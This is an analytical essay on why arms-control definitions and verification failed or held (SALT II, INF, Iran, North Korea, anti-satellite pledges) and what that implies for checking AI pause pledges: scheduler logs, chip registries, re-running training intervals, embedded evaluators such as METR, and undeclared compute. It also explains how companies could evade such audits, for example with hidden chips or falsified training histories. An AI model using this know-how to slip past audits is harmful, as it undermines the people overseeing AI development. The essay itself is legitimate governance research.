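SALT II allowed each country to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. Its drafters had learned from the dispute over "heavy" and defined a new type in detail. A missile was new if it differed from every ICBM tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages, in the type of propellant in any stage, or by more than 5% in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. A country could adjust the dimensions and weights of its new missile during early tests, but had to keep them within 5% of the values reached at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner.

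The definition led to a dispute within four years. In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile the United States called the SS-24, and declared it to be its one new type. In early 1983 it began testing another, the SS-25, and maintained that this was a modernised version of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports both sides' positions on the measurements. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50% above the SS-13's. The Soviet chief of staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

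The treaty gave a tolerance of 5% but no list of the existing missiles' weights. The two countries agreed to exchange data on how many launchers and bombers each had, but the Soviet Union would not disclose its missiles' specifications, so the United States had to calculate them from observed test flights. For a true difference of 5% to look like 50%, US analysts would have had to underestimate the old missile by about 18% and overestimate the new one by about 18%. Errors that large, in the directions Akhromeyev described, seem unlikely, but nobody outside the two governments could rule them out.

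Official US findings became firmer over time. A January 1984 fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984) described the evidence as "somewhat ambiguous" and the SS-25 as a probable violation. By February 1985, the finding no longer included the word "probable," according to Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. The Soviet news agency Tass called the charges mythical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

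The United States had a second argument that did not require comparing the two missiles. SALT II also required that a single-warhead missile of an existing type, if it had a device for aiming the warhead, carry a warhead weighing at least half of its throw-weight, so that a country could not quickly convert the missile to carry several warheads. The 1984 fact sheet argued that if the SS-25 was an existing type, it broke this rule instead. Overlapping rules like these make it harder for a party to avoid a limit by reclassifying what it has built. In this case, however, the evidence for the second argument came from a single test.

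The lack of data resulted partly from another loosely worded clause. During a test flight, a missile transmits performance data, called telemetry, typically over 40 to 60 channels. Each country intercepted the other's telemetry, and SALT II let both encrypt it except when this "impedes verification of compliance". US negotiators conceded that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call". Soviet encryption reportedly rose sharply around 1981, and US officials said it was most extensive on the SS-25, so the clause failed on the missile whose throw-weight was in dispute. A list of channels that had to stay readable would have been easier to enforce, but it would also have told each side more about what the other could intercept. US intelligence methods were so sensitive that for years American negotiators had orders not even to mention encryption.

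Ralph Earle, who led the US negotiating team at the end of the SALT II talks, thought the Soviets encrypted more because the United States had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. From 1981 the two countries followed SALT II only as a political commitment, each promising not to undercut it as long as the other did the same. According to *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987), Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits, giving Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason. The United States stopped observing them in practice on 28 November, when it deployed another bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

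The commission that had settled the disputes of the 1970s made no progress on this one. Reagan complained that the Soviets had not corrected any of the violations found under SALT II. But he also called the treaty "flawed" and noted that the United States had never ratified it and that it would have expired by then anyway. A private forum probably works best when both parties still want to keep the agreement.

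START, the strategic arms treaty that followed, had a separate protocol on throw-weight, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The protocol included procedures for measuring the throw-weight of existing and new missile types, notifying the other side of the figures and resolving disputes about them.

### Banning a whole class

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 made many of these comparisons unnecessary. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to possess, produce or flight-test any ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. After the deadline for destroying the missiles, a single one of the banned class was enough to show a violation, so verifiers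 did not have to count missiles or decide whether one was heavy or new.

The treaty worked very well for the declared missiles. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers (Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). The United States permanently stationed inspectors at a missile factory in Votkinsk, where they could X-ray missiles at the exit gate. In March 1990 the Soviets objected to the American procedures and blocked the X-rays for ten days, until the procedures changed.

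Most of the violations the US government reported were minor. For example, the Soviets briefly parked some SS-20 missiles and launchers just outside two sites where they were due to be destroyed, and the site boundaries were redrawn in response. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attributes most of the problems to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

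A more serious problem came from the requirement that each party eliminate "its" missiles. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s, a type that the treaty covered. The United States then learned that the Soviet Union had supplied 72 SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, none of which had signed the treaty. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred them before the treaty entered into force. The US government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on elimination.

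American negotiators did not ask about missiles held by allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned but controlled jointly with the United States. Both sides had a reason to avoid the question. Rival AI companies could similarly avoid asking about models trained by partners, if each had a partner it preferred not to mention.

### Tests from a fixed launcher

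A dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, ended the INF Treaty. The treaty did not ban missiles based on ships or aircraft, and their developers sometimes need to test them on land, so it allowed tests from a fixed launcher on the ground as long as the country did not intend to base the missile on land.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement, gives the US account of how Russia used this allowance. Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Seen separately, the long flights looked like tests of a naval or air-launched weapon, and the short ones like tests of a missile below the treaty's range. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile that could fly the prohibited distance.

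The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains that once Russia had tested the missile to the longer range, putting it on a mobile ground launcher broke the treaty, however short the flights from that launcher were. The allowance was therefore not a loophole, although it helped Russia disguise what it was doing.

The allowance was weak because it depended on intent, which a satellite cannot observe. SALT II had handled a similar problem by relying on what a country had tested. If a launcher had launched an ICBM, every launcher of that type counted as an ICBM launcher. If a cruise missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, it counted as capable of that range. A permanent ban on using mobile ground launchers for any missile tested beyond 500 kilometres, together with advance notice of each fixed-launcher test, would have left less room for disguise. An AI pledge that exempts a training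 run "intended for safety research" has the same weakness. Compliance would be easier to check if the pledge stated what the company may never do with the resulting model.

Inspections might have helped too, but the treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. According to *9M729 (SSC-8)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia reportedly began developing the missile covertly in the mid-2000s. The Novator bureau designed it, so inspectors at the factory gate in Votkinsk might have missed it even if they had stayed, because monitoring one factory shows only what that factory produces.

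The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and first publicly accused it of violating the INF Treaty in 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how the US government gradually released its evidence. In 2016 the State Department specified that the violation involved a cruise missile that met the treaty's definition, but the government did not publish the missile's Russian name until late 2017. Secrecy probably protected intelligence sources, but it also made the charge hard for anyone else to assess. Russia has consistently denied the charge and made accusations of its own.

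In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the INF Treaty. The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018) quotes a US official offering three remedies: get rid of the missile, get rid of the launcher, or verifiably reduce the missile's range. Russia accepted none of them, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

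### Iran's suspension becomes a list

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The product can fuel a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb. In October 2003, after inspectors had found undeclared nuclear work, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany in Tehran that it would suspend enrichment. The statement did not spell out which activities this covered, and Iran went on making centrifuge components. Making components is not enrichment, but it lets a country enrich much faster when the suspension ends, a buildup that in AI terms is called an overhang.

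The three European governments tried to settle the definition in Brussels in February 2004. According to MEMRI, a research institute that translates Middle Eastern media, Iran specified that its suspension included the manufacture, assembly and testing of centrifuges and their parts, and the Europeans pledged in return to have Iran's case closed at the June board meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The board condemned Iran instead, and Iran resumed work, arguing that it had agreed only to a temporary halt. The clearer definition lasted only a few months because the parties had tied it to a political bargain that failed.

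By the autumn the IAEA board had called on Iran to suspend all enrichment-related activities immediately, and it specifically included making or importing centrifuge components, as a November report by the IAEA (2004) recounts. The Paris Agreement of 15 November used similar language. Its text, circulated by the IAEA (2004), committed Iran to suspending:

- making or importing gas centrifuges or parts for them;
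- assembling, installing, testing or running centrifuges;
- separating plutonium, or building or operating a plant to do so;
- all tests and production at any uranium conversion plant.

Conversion turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. Because it comes before enrichment, a narrow reading of "enrichment" would have left it out. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, links the list directly to the Europeans' experience with the ambiguous Tehran statement. The list was meant to give Iran, the Europeans and the IAEA a common understanding of what "enrichment-related" work meant. The agreement also invited the IAEA to verify the suspension, and timed it so that inspectors could confirm it before the board met later that month.

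Within days of the suspension taking effect on 22 November, Iran insisted on exempting 20 centrifuges. Hardliners in Tehran wanted them for research, according to AFP (2004). Twenty centrifuges could produce very little enriched uranium, but operating them would have let engineers keep learning how to run them. Because the list already covered testing and operating any centrifuge, Iran had to ask openly for an exemption. It withdrew the demand on 28 November and agreed to let the IAEA monitor the machines. One outside expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Drops Key Demand, Agrees to Suspend Nuclear Enrichment* saw the episode as a "negotiating gambit" before the next round of talks.

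In August 2005 Iran informed the IAEA that it would restart conversion at its Isfahan plant, and then did so. The Paris definition listed conversion among the suspended activities, so the restart clearly ended the full suspension. The definition held in the sense that Iran could leave the arrangement but could not plausibly claim to be complying with it while doing the prohibited work.

The Paris Agreement was much less clear about how long the suspension should last. Iran would sustain it "while negotiations proceed" on a long-term agreement. This wording was compatible with both the Europeans' hope of making the suspension permanent and Iran's view that it was temporary. A fixed minimum term might have exposed this disagreement earlier, but it could not have forced Iran to continue a suspension it had described throughout as voluntary.

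### The Leap Day statements

On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea issued separate statements on the results of talks in Beijing. In the US statement, *U.S.-DPRK Bilateral Discussions* (Nuland, 2012), North Korea agreed to stop testing nuclear devices, launching long-range missiles, and enriching uranium or doing other nuclear work at its Yongbyon site. CSIS's *U.S.-DPRK Food/Nuclear Announcement* explains that the United States would finalise arrangements for 240,000 tonnes of food aid.

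North Korea's statement, reported by China Daily (2012), added that the arrangement would apply "while productive dialogues continue", so the end of the moratorium depended on whether North Korea considered the talks productive. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *N.Korea Agrees to Nuclear, Missile and Uranium Enrichment Activity Moratoria* (2012) reported on the day of the announcement that the statements appeared to match on the main points but differed in nuance and detail. As in the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium, the parties had no shared text to settle these differences. Even where the statements agreed, they had gaps. The promise on enrichment named Yongbyon, so it did not cover plants elsewhere.

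The word "missile" left it unclear whether the deal covered satellite launches. On 16 March North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. The first stages of a satellite launcher and a long-range missile can be nearly identical, and a satellite launch tests engines, stage separation and guidance for both. US officials said they had warned the North Koreans during the talks that a satellite launch would break the deal, but neither public statement mentioned satellites. North Korea launched the rocket on 13 April. It failed soon after lift-off, and the United States suspended the food aid.

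North Korea had announced the launch in advance, so detection was not a problem. Better wording was also available from a 2009 UN Security Council resolution, which had demanded that North Korea carry out no launch "using ballistic missile technology". That phrase covers the rocket whatever it carries. The American negotiators may have judged that North Korea would reject it, in which case the two sides had no real agreement about rockets. Insisting on the phrase might have prevented the deal, but the United States would have discovered the disagreement in February instead of March.

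An AI company could similarly exploit a pledge by calling a new model a research prototype. The remedy is to define the restricted activity by its technical content, regardless of its name or declared purpose.

### Anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States unilaterally promised not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" and called on other countries to do the same (White House, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space*, 2022). In a direct-ascent test, a missile launched from Earth strikes a satellite without first going into orbit.

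Both adjectives make the pledge easier to check. Others can see a missile launch, and a destroyed satellite leaves debris that anyone with suitable radars can track, often for years. The debris is also the main harm the pledge is meant to prevent. Harris warned when announcing the pledge that a fragment as small as a grain of sand could cause serious damage. SpacePolicyOnline's *VP Harris Pledges No U.S. Destructive ASAT Tests* (2022) notes that Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites the previous November, endangering the crew of the International Space Station. In this case the observable evidence is almost the same thing as the danger, which is rare among the units that could be used to define an AI pause.

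The pledge is clear but narrow. It does not cover a satellite that manoeuvres close to another and disables it, a laser that blinds a satellite's sensors, or radio jamming. A country can also fire an interceptor at an empty point in space and measure how close it comes, which creates no debris from a target and probably gives engineers much of the information they would get from a real collision. Nor does the pledge restrict building anti-satellite missiles or using them in a war. These omissions are mostly harmless if the purpose is to keep orbits clean, but they mean the pledge does little to limit anti-satellite weapons.

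It is also somewhat unclear what counts as "testing". In 2008 a US warship used an interceptor missile to destroy a failing American satellite (Madhani 2022, *White House commits to barring anti-satellite missile tests*). The US government said at the time that it was protecting people from the satellite's toxic fuel, but SpacePolicyOnline counts the United States among four countries that have shot at their own satellites to show that they could. A government that repeated the 2008 operation could say that it was not a test. The 1963 nuclear test ban avoided this problem by covering explosions for any purpose.

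The pledge has also faced little pressure. When the United States made it, more than 14 years had passed since its last such interception. A promise to give up something one rarely does is easier to define and keep, so this case is weaker evidence than the others of how a narrow definition would hold up when a party badly wants to break its promise. An AI company that promises not to do something it had no plans to do is in a similar position.

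### Three kinds of failure

When an arrangement breaks down, it helps to ask whether full knowledge of the facts would settle the dispute. It would not for the SS-19 or the North Korean satellite, because everyone could know exactly what the other side had built or launched and still disagree about whether the promise covered it. More inspectors will not fix this gap in the wording. The parties need to agree on a definition before work on the restricted item moves ahead, preferably with a list of included activities, as in Paris. They also need a way to decide about activities the list omits, because no drafter will think of everything.

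The SS-25 dispute was largely about measurement. Both governments accepted the 5% rule but disagreed about the throw-weights. Tightening the rule to 3% would have made matters worse, since the available estimates were already too rough for 5%. The parties lacked a declared baseline, an agreed method and access to the data. Without these, politics can decide whether a violation is found. Hafemeister recalls that in 1987 US agencies split three to three on whether Soviet nuclear yields showed a probable violation, and Reagan broke the tie.

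If the US account is right, Russia cheated with the 9M729 missile: the prohibition was clear, and Russia concealed the purpose of its tests because it understood what the treaty banned. No wording can prevent deliberate cheating, so a verifier can only try to detect it early enough for the other parties to protect themselves. During the INF hearings, Paul Nitze, a former US arms negotiator, similarly defined effective verification as the United States' ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

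It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred, because a cheater has an incentive to claim that the wording is unclear or the measurement wrong. The Soviet defence of the SS-25 may have been sincere or an excuse. This is a strong reason to define terms precisely even when a party is dishonest. That party can still cheat, but with fewer innocent explanations available, it has to either hide the activity or openly abandon the promise, as Iran did in 2005.

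In an AI pause, a dispute over whether post-training counts towards a compute limit would come from a gap in the pledge's wording, which one sentence could fill in advance. If two auditors get different FLOP totals from the same records, the company has to give them better data or agree on a method. None of these steps would reveal a training run in a data centre the company never declared.

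## What evidence a verifier can collect

A verifier has to check that a company's declaration is both true and complete. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this work by whether the computing was declared. For declared computing, the verifier confirms how the company made its models and whether they have the properties the rules require. To find undeclared computing, the verifier accounts for all the computing in known data centres, then searches for data centres or scattered collections of chips that nobody has declared.

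### Evidence from outside the company

Frontier-scale computing is physically hard to hide. A site with 30,000 chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts, including their share of networking and cooling, would draw 45 megawatts day and night. That requires a substation and rows of cooling units, which satellites can photograph during construction. If a verifier can get the site's electricity records, it can use them to calculate an upper limit on how much computing the site has done. The records are weaker evidence of what the computing was for. A long training run draws power steadily, while the power used to serve customers tends to rise and fall over the day, but this difference is harder to see if the company runs other jobs during the quiet hours.

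Chip sales indicate how many chips a company should have. Few firms make the most capable AI chips, and the United States already controls their export to more than a dozen countries, so records exist for many sales. A registry would also list each chip's owner, location and every resale, and an inspector could compare the list with the serial numbers in the racks. Orders for transformers and network switches, leases on data-centre space and job advertisements give earlier hints of expansion, though a pause pledge may well allow expansion.

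Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger methods. Public releases, for example, show what a company can do only after a delay, and if a company never releases a model, outsiders may not learn that it exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked inside Anthropic this autumn. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful dates METR saw was the day a model became available to most employees.

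### Evidence from inside

The best starting point inside a company is usually the log of its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. The log shows who started each job, which chips it used and for how long, so a verifier can multiply chips by time to get chip-hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies also record the code and datasets behind each research job, so that auditors can verify disclosures of compute by purpose. Because the company writes the log, the verifier needs to compare it with evidence that is harder to edit, such as electricity bills or invoices from cloud providers.

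A verifier can check a company's log of chip use against network traffic. Chips that train a single large model exchange results constantly, while chips that serve customers mostly work in small groups. If the log lists 10,000 chips as serving customers but the traffic shows all 10,000 working together, the company would need to explain the discrepancy. A verifier can also collect checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training, which show that a run happened and how far it got.

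Staff can explain what the records leave out. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their value depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are. Interviews have a similar weakness because some people lie well. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. The inspectors might also direct AI agents to search the company's data for possible violations. Agents could read far more than a human team, but if they are the company's own, the verifier is partly relying on the party it is checking.

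| Evidence | Pledges it helps to check | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images, power and cooling | Limits on compute, as a rough ceiling | What the chips are doing |
| Chip sales and registries | Any limit on compute | Rented, resold or unregistered chips |
| Scheduler logs and chip-hours | Run starts, FLOP per run, research compute | The company writes the log |
| Network traffic | Run starts | The purpose of the run |
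| Code and checkpoints | FLOP per run, pretraining loss, capability | Files the company does not hand over |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Every unit, including kinds of research and internal use | People may lie or stay silent |

### Repeating part of a training run

A verifier can test a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a Google DeepMind model, built a scheme for monitoring AI training around this idea. In outline, it would work like this:

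1. During training, the company saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the code, the data in the order used and the random settings. It gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but it will no longer match if the company alters the file later.
2. Software built into the chips occasionally records the weights in their memory. An inspector visits randomly chosen chips and checks that what they recorded belongs to a declared run.
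3. After training, the verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
4. On a computer that both sides trust, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the two should match closely rather than exactly.
5. The verifier adds up the compute in all the declared runs and compares it with what the company's chips could have done in that time.

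Verifiers can reduce the computation needed by repeating only a random sample of a run's intervals. If a company has falsified 50 of 1,000 intervals, a verifier who repeats 60 chosen at random has less than a 5% chance of missing all the false ones, and uses about 6% of the computation of the full run. If the company has falsified only 10, the same sample size misses them all more than half the time, so the method is much better at catching a largely invented history than a small edit.

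The first four steps test the declared run. Only the fifth can show that the chips did nothing else, and it is the least precise. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would do 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at full speed. If power meter readings show that they ran at between 35% and 45% of full speed, they did between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the declared runs add up to 0.9 × 10²⁶, up to 0.3 × 10²⁶ operations could be undeclared.

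Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than pretraining because the model generates much of its own training material as it attempts tasks, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything that follows. A dishonest company might also prepare code and data to make a false history pass the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such material as an open research problem.

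### Monitoring chips, networks and power

Re-computation depends on an independent record of what the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to create one. Security features inside the chips could log their activity. This would probably leave the smallest margin of error, but a verifier would have to trust the chip's supplier, and companies might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Network taps, devices that both sides have vetted, could intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared job. Sensors outside the chips could measure power and other physical signs to test whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. Engineers could fit some taps and sensors to existing data centres, although the strongest taps need redesigned hardware.

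Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, expect that parties could circumvent the chip-based methods, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. They outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified, and they think whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also concluded in 2024 that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that access such as physical inspection of data centres could often take their place.

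AI Frontiers is more optimistic, arguing that combining simple techniques would make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed. The disagreement is partly about who would cheat. A large secret run would be risky today for a company with inspectors in its offices, thousands of employees and no state protecting it. A government that controls the inspectors' movements and can punish whistleblowers would be harder to catch. Even for companies, Dean and Larsen argue that their own basic auditing method is not robust enough for a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat.

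Monitoring could also expose honest parties' models and code to theft, and it concentrates information in the hands of whoever runs it. Baker and colleagues would limit these risks by monitoring only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Smaller experiments would therefore go unmonitored.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

While this hardware is under development, companies have begun giving evaluators internal access. In September Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access because outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have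 caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banks because Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR has over it. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The objection about authority matters more for a pause, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for finding something. A company under a voluntary pledge can end a verifier's access when it becomes inconvenient, although its withdrawal would at least be visible.

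On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

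OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator's access depends on what its assessment needs. METR, for instance, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including checkpoints and monitoring records. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

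The OpenAI assessments focus mainly on how models behave and whether safeguards work. An evaluator checking a pause would instead have to trace what every large group of chips was doing. Access to checkpoints and training records would help, but only for the runs the company chose to show.

### What METR's reviews reveal about access

METR's October review of Anthropic came too early to test the new arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

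METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence, including about fifteen interviews and data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work came before the October announcement. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

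Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a list of the evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. This is much better than silent redaction because readers know which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.

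Redaction might be less of a problem for a pause pledge. Explaining why research has sped up requires disclosing a company's most valuable secrets, but a short statement such as "no pretraining run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP" reveals little. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but it would know exactly what the auditor had confirmed.

The wording matters most when a result is close to a threshold. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models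 posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also faced limits on what it could examine, apart from what it could publish. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which was the part of the assessment closest to verifying a limit on development. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and its disclosure that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A pledge could reduce these problems by listing in advance the records the auditor may see and requiring the company to publish any refusal.

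### Who is checking whom

The same evidence convinces some audiences more than others. A company that wants to convince the public can publish some numbers and an auditor's conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company allocates compute, and promises that outside evaluators will monitor such measures. But Anthropic also says it cannot fully share some information, such as information about compute and training. The public will therefore seldom see the records behind the published figures and the auditor's conclusion.

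Rival companies understand the evidence better and have more reason to want it, so none will open its records to another. A shared auditor is the obvious solution. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping a common pledge without revealing either company's methods. Rivals would also need a quick answer. The November assessment took eleven weeks, and a company that had stopped its own training would not want to wait that long to learn that a competitor had continued training.

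Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept an auditor that the other can pressure. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, when Vice President Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. Reassurance would have to come from inspectors, jointly vetted devices and each side's own intelligence agencies. Each state could learn how many chips the other was running and whether the declared computing jobs were real, ideally without seeing the models. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing an inspection could itself count as a breach.

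Such an arrangement is a long way off. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this would not let either side see into the other's data centres. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, cited in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, does not expect the US-China dialogue to be about arms control, but thinks it could produce a way to manage crises.

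### Undeclared compute

No method of checking declared compute can detect prohibited work done on undeclared compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this weakness affects nearly every proposal for pacing AI development short of switching off the chips. A company can also mislead auditors about the compute it does declare.

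Hidden chips can also undermine pledges that never mention compute. A company that promises to wait before using a new model for research could secretly run the model on such chips. It could also do the research with another company's released model, and the work would appear in the other company's records as ordinary customer use. A company that promises to stop at a certain capability level could keep a stronger model at an undeclared site. The main exception is a ban on public release, since hidden chips do not help anyone release a model unnoticed.

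How much hidden compute a verifier can tolerate depends on what the pledge restricts. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and the registry could miss 5% of them, or 5,000 chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate, the missing chips could do about 0.3 × 10²⁶ operations in six months. That is well below a threshold of 10²⁶ for a single run, which would take about 16,000 such chips over the same period. But it is enough for a great many small experiments, so the same error is a much bigger problem for a pledge that restricts research.

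A verifier can start from chip makers' sales and trace where each chip went. Rented computing needs separate attention because the user doesn't own the chips. For what these methods miss, the verifier depends on electricity data, intelligence and people willing to talk. A hidden site large enough for a frontier training run needs builders, technicians and a power supply, so a large violation is easier to find than a small one.

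The drafter can also make concealment itself a breach, much as the INF Treaty made mere possession of a banned missile a breach. If a pledge requires the company to declare every site where it owns or rents more than a set number of chips, a verifier who finds an undeclared site above that number can show a breach without proving what ran there.

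## Restricting the start of a training run

In the simplest pause pledge, a company promises not to begin training its next model before a given date. Training starts at a particular moment, so a chief executive can announce the pledge in one sentence. The pledge also takes effect before the model exists, when there are no weights to steal, staff cannot use the model for research, and it cannot attack anyone during a test.

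The difficulty is in saying which training the pledge covers and when it has begun.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable".

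That April, neither a developer about to start a training run nor an auditor could have known whether the letter covered it. Developers could forecast a large model's pretraining loss from smaller runs, but they learned what the model could do mainly by testing it after training. Comparing the planned model's size or training compute with GPT-4's would not have worked either, because OpenAI had not disclosed those figures.

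Even after a model is trained, whether it is "more powerful" than another can depend on how the two are tested. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when the prompt included five worked examples, but Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% when each model reasoned through every question 32 times.

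No leading developer announced that it was joining the pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI the same month. Sam Altman complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, but he told a Senate committee in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. OpenAI may therefore have roughly complied with the letter without agreeing to it, while continuing to improve GPT-4. Google may have broken the letter's terms by training Gemini, but it could not have known that in May.

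*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their current models for dangerous capabilities, which avoids comparing models that do not exist yet. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers do the same once they learn of the result. People could still dispute the test, but they could run it on an existing model. The companies would still have to define what they are pausing, and new training runs are an obvious candidate.

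### Anthropic moves a start date

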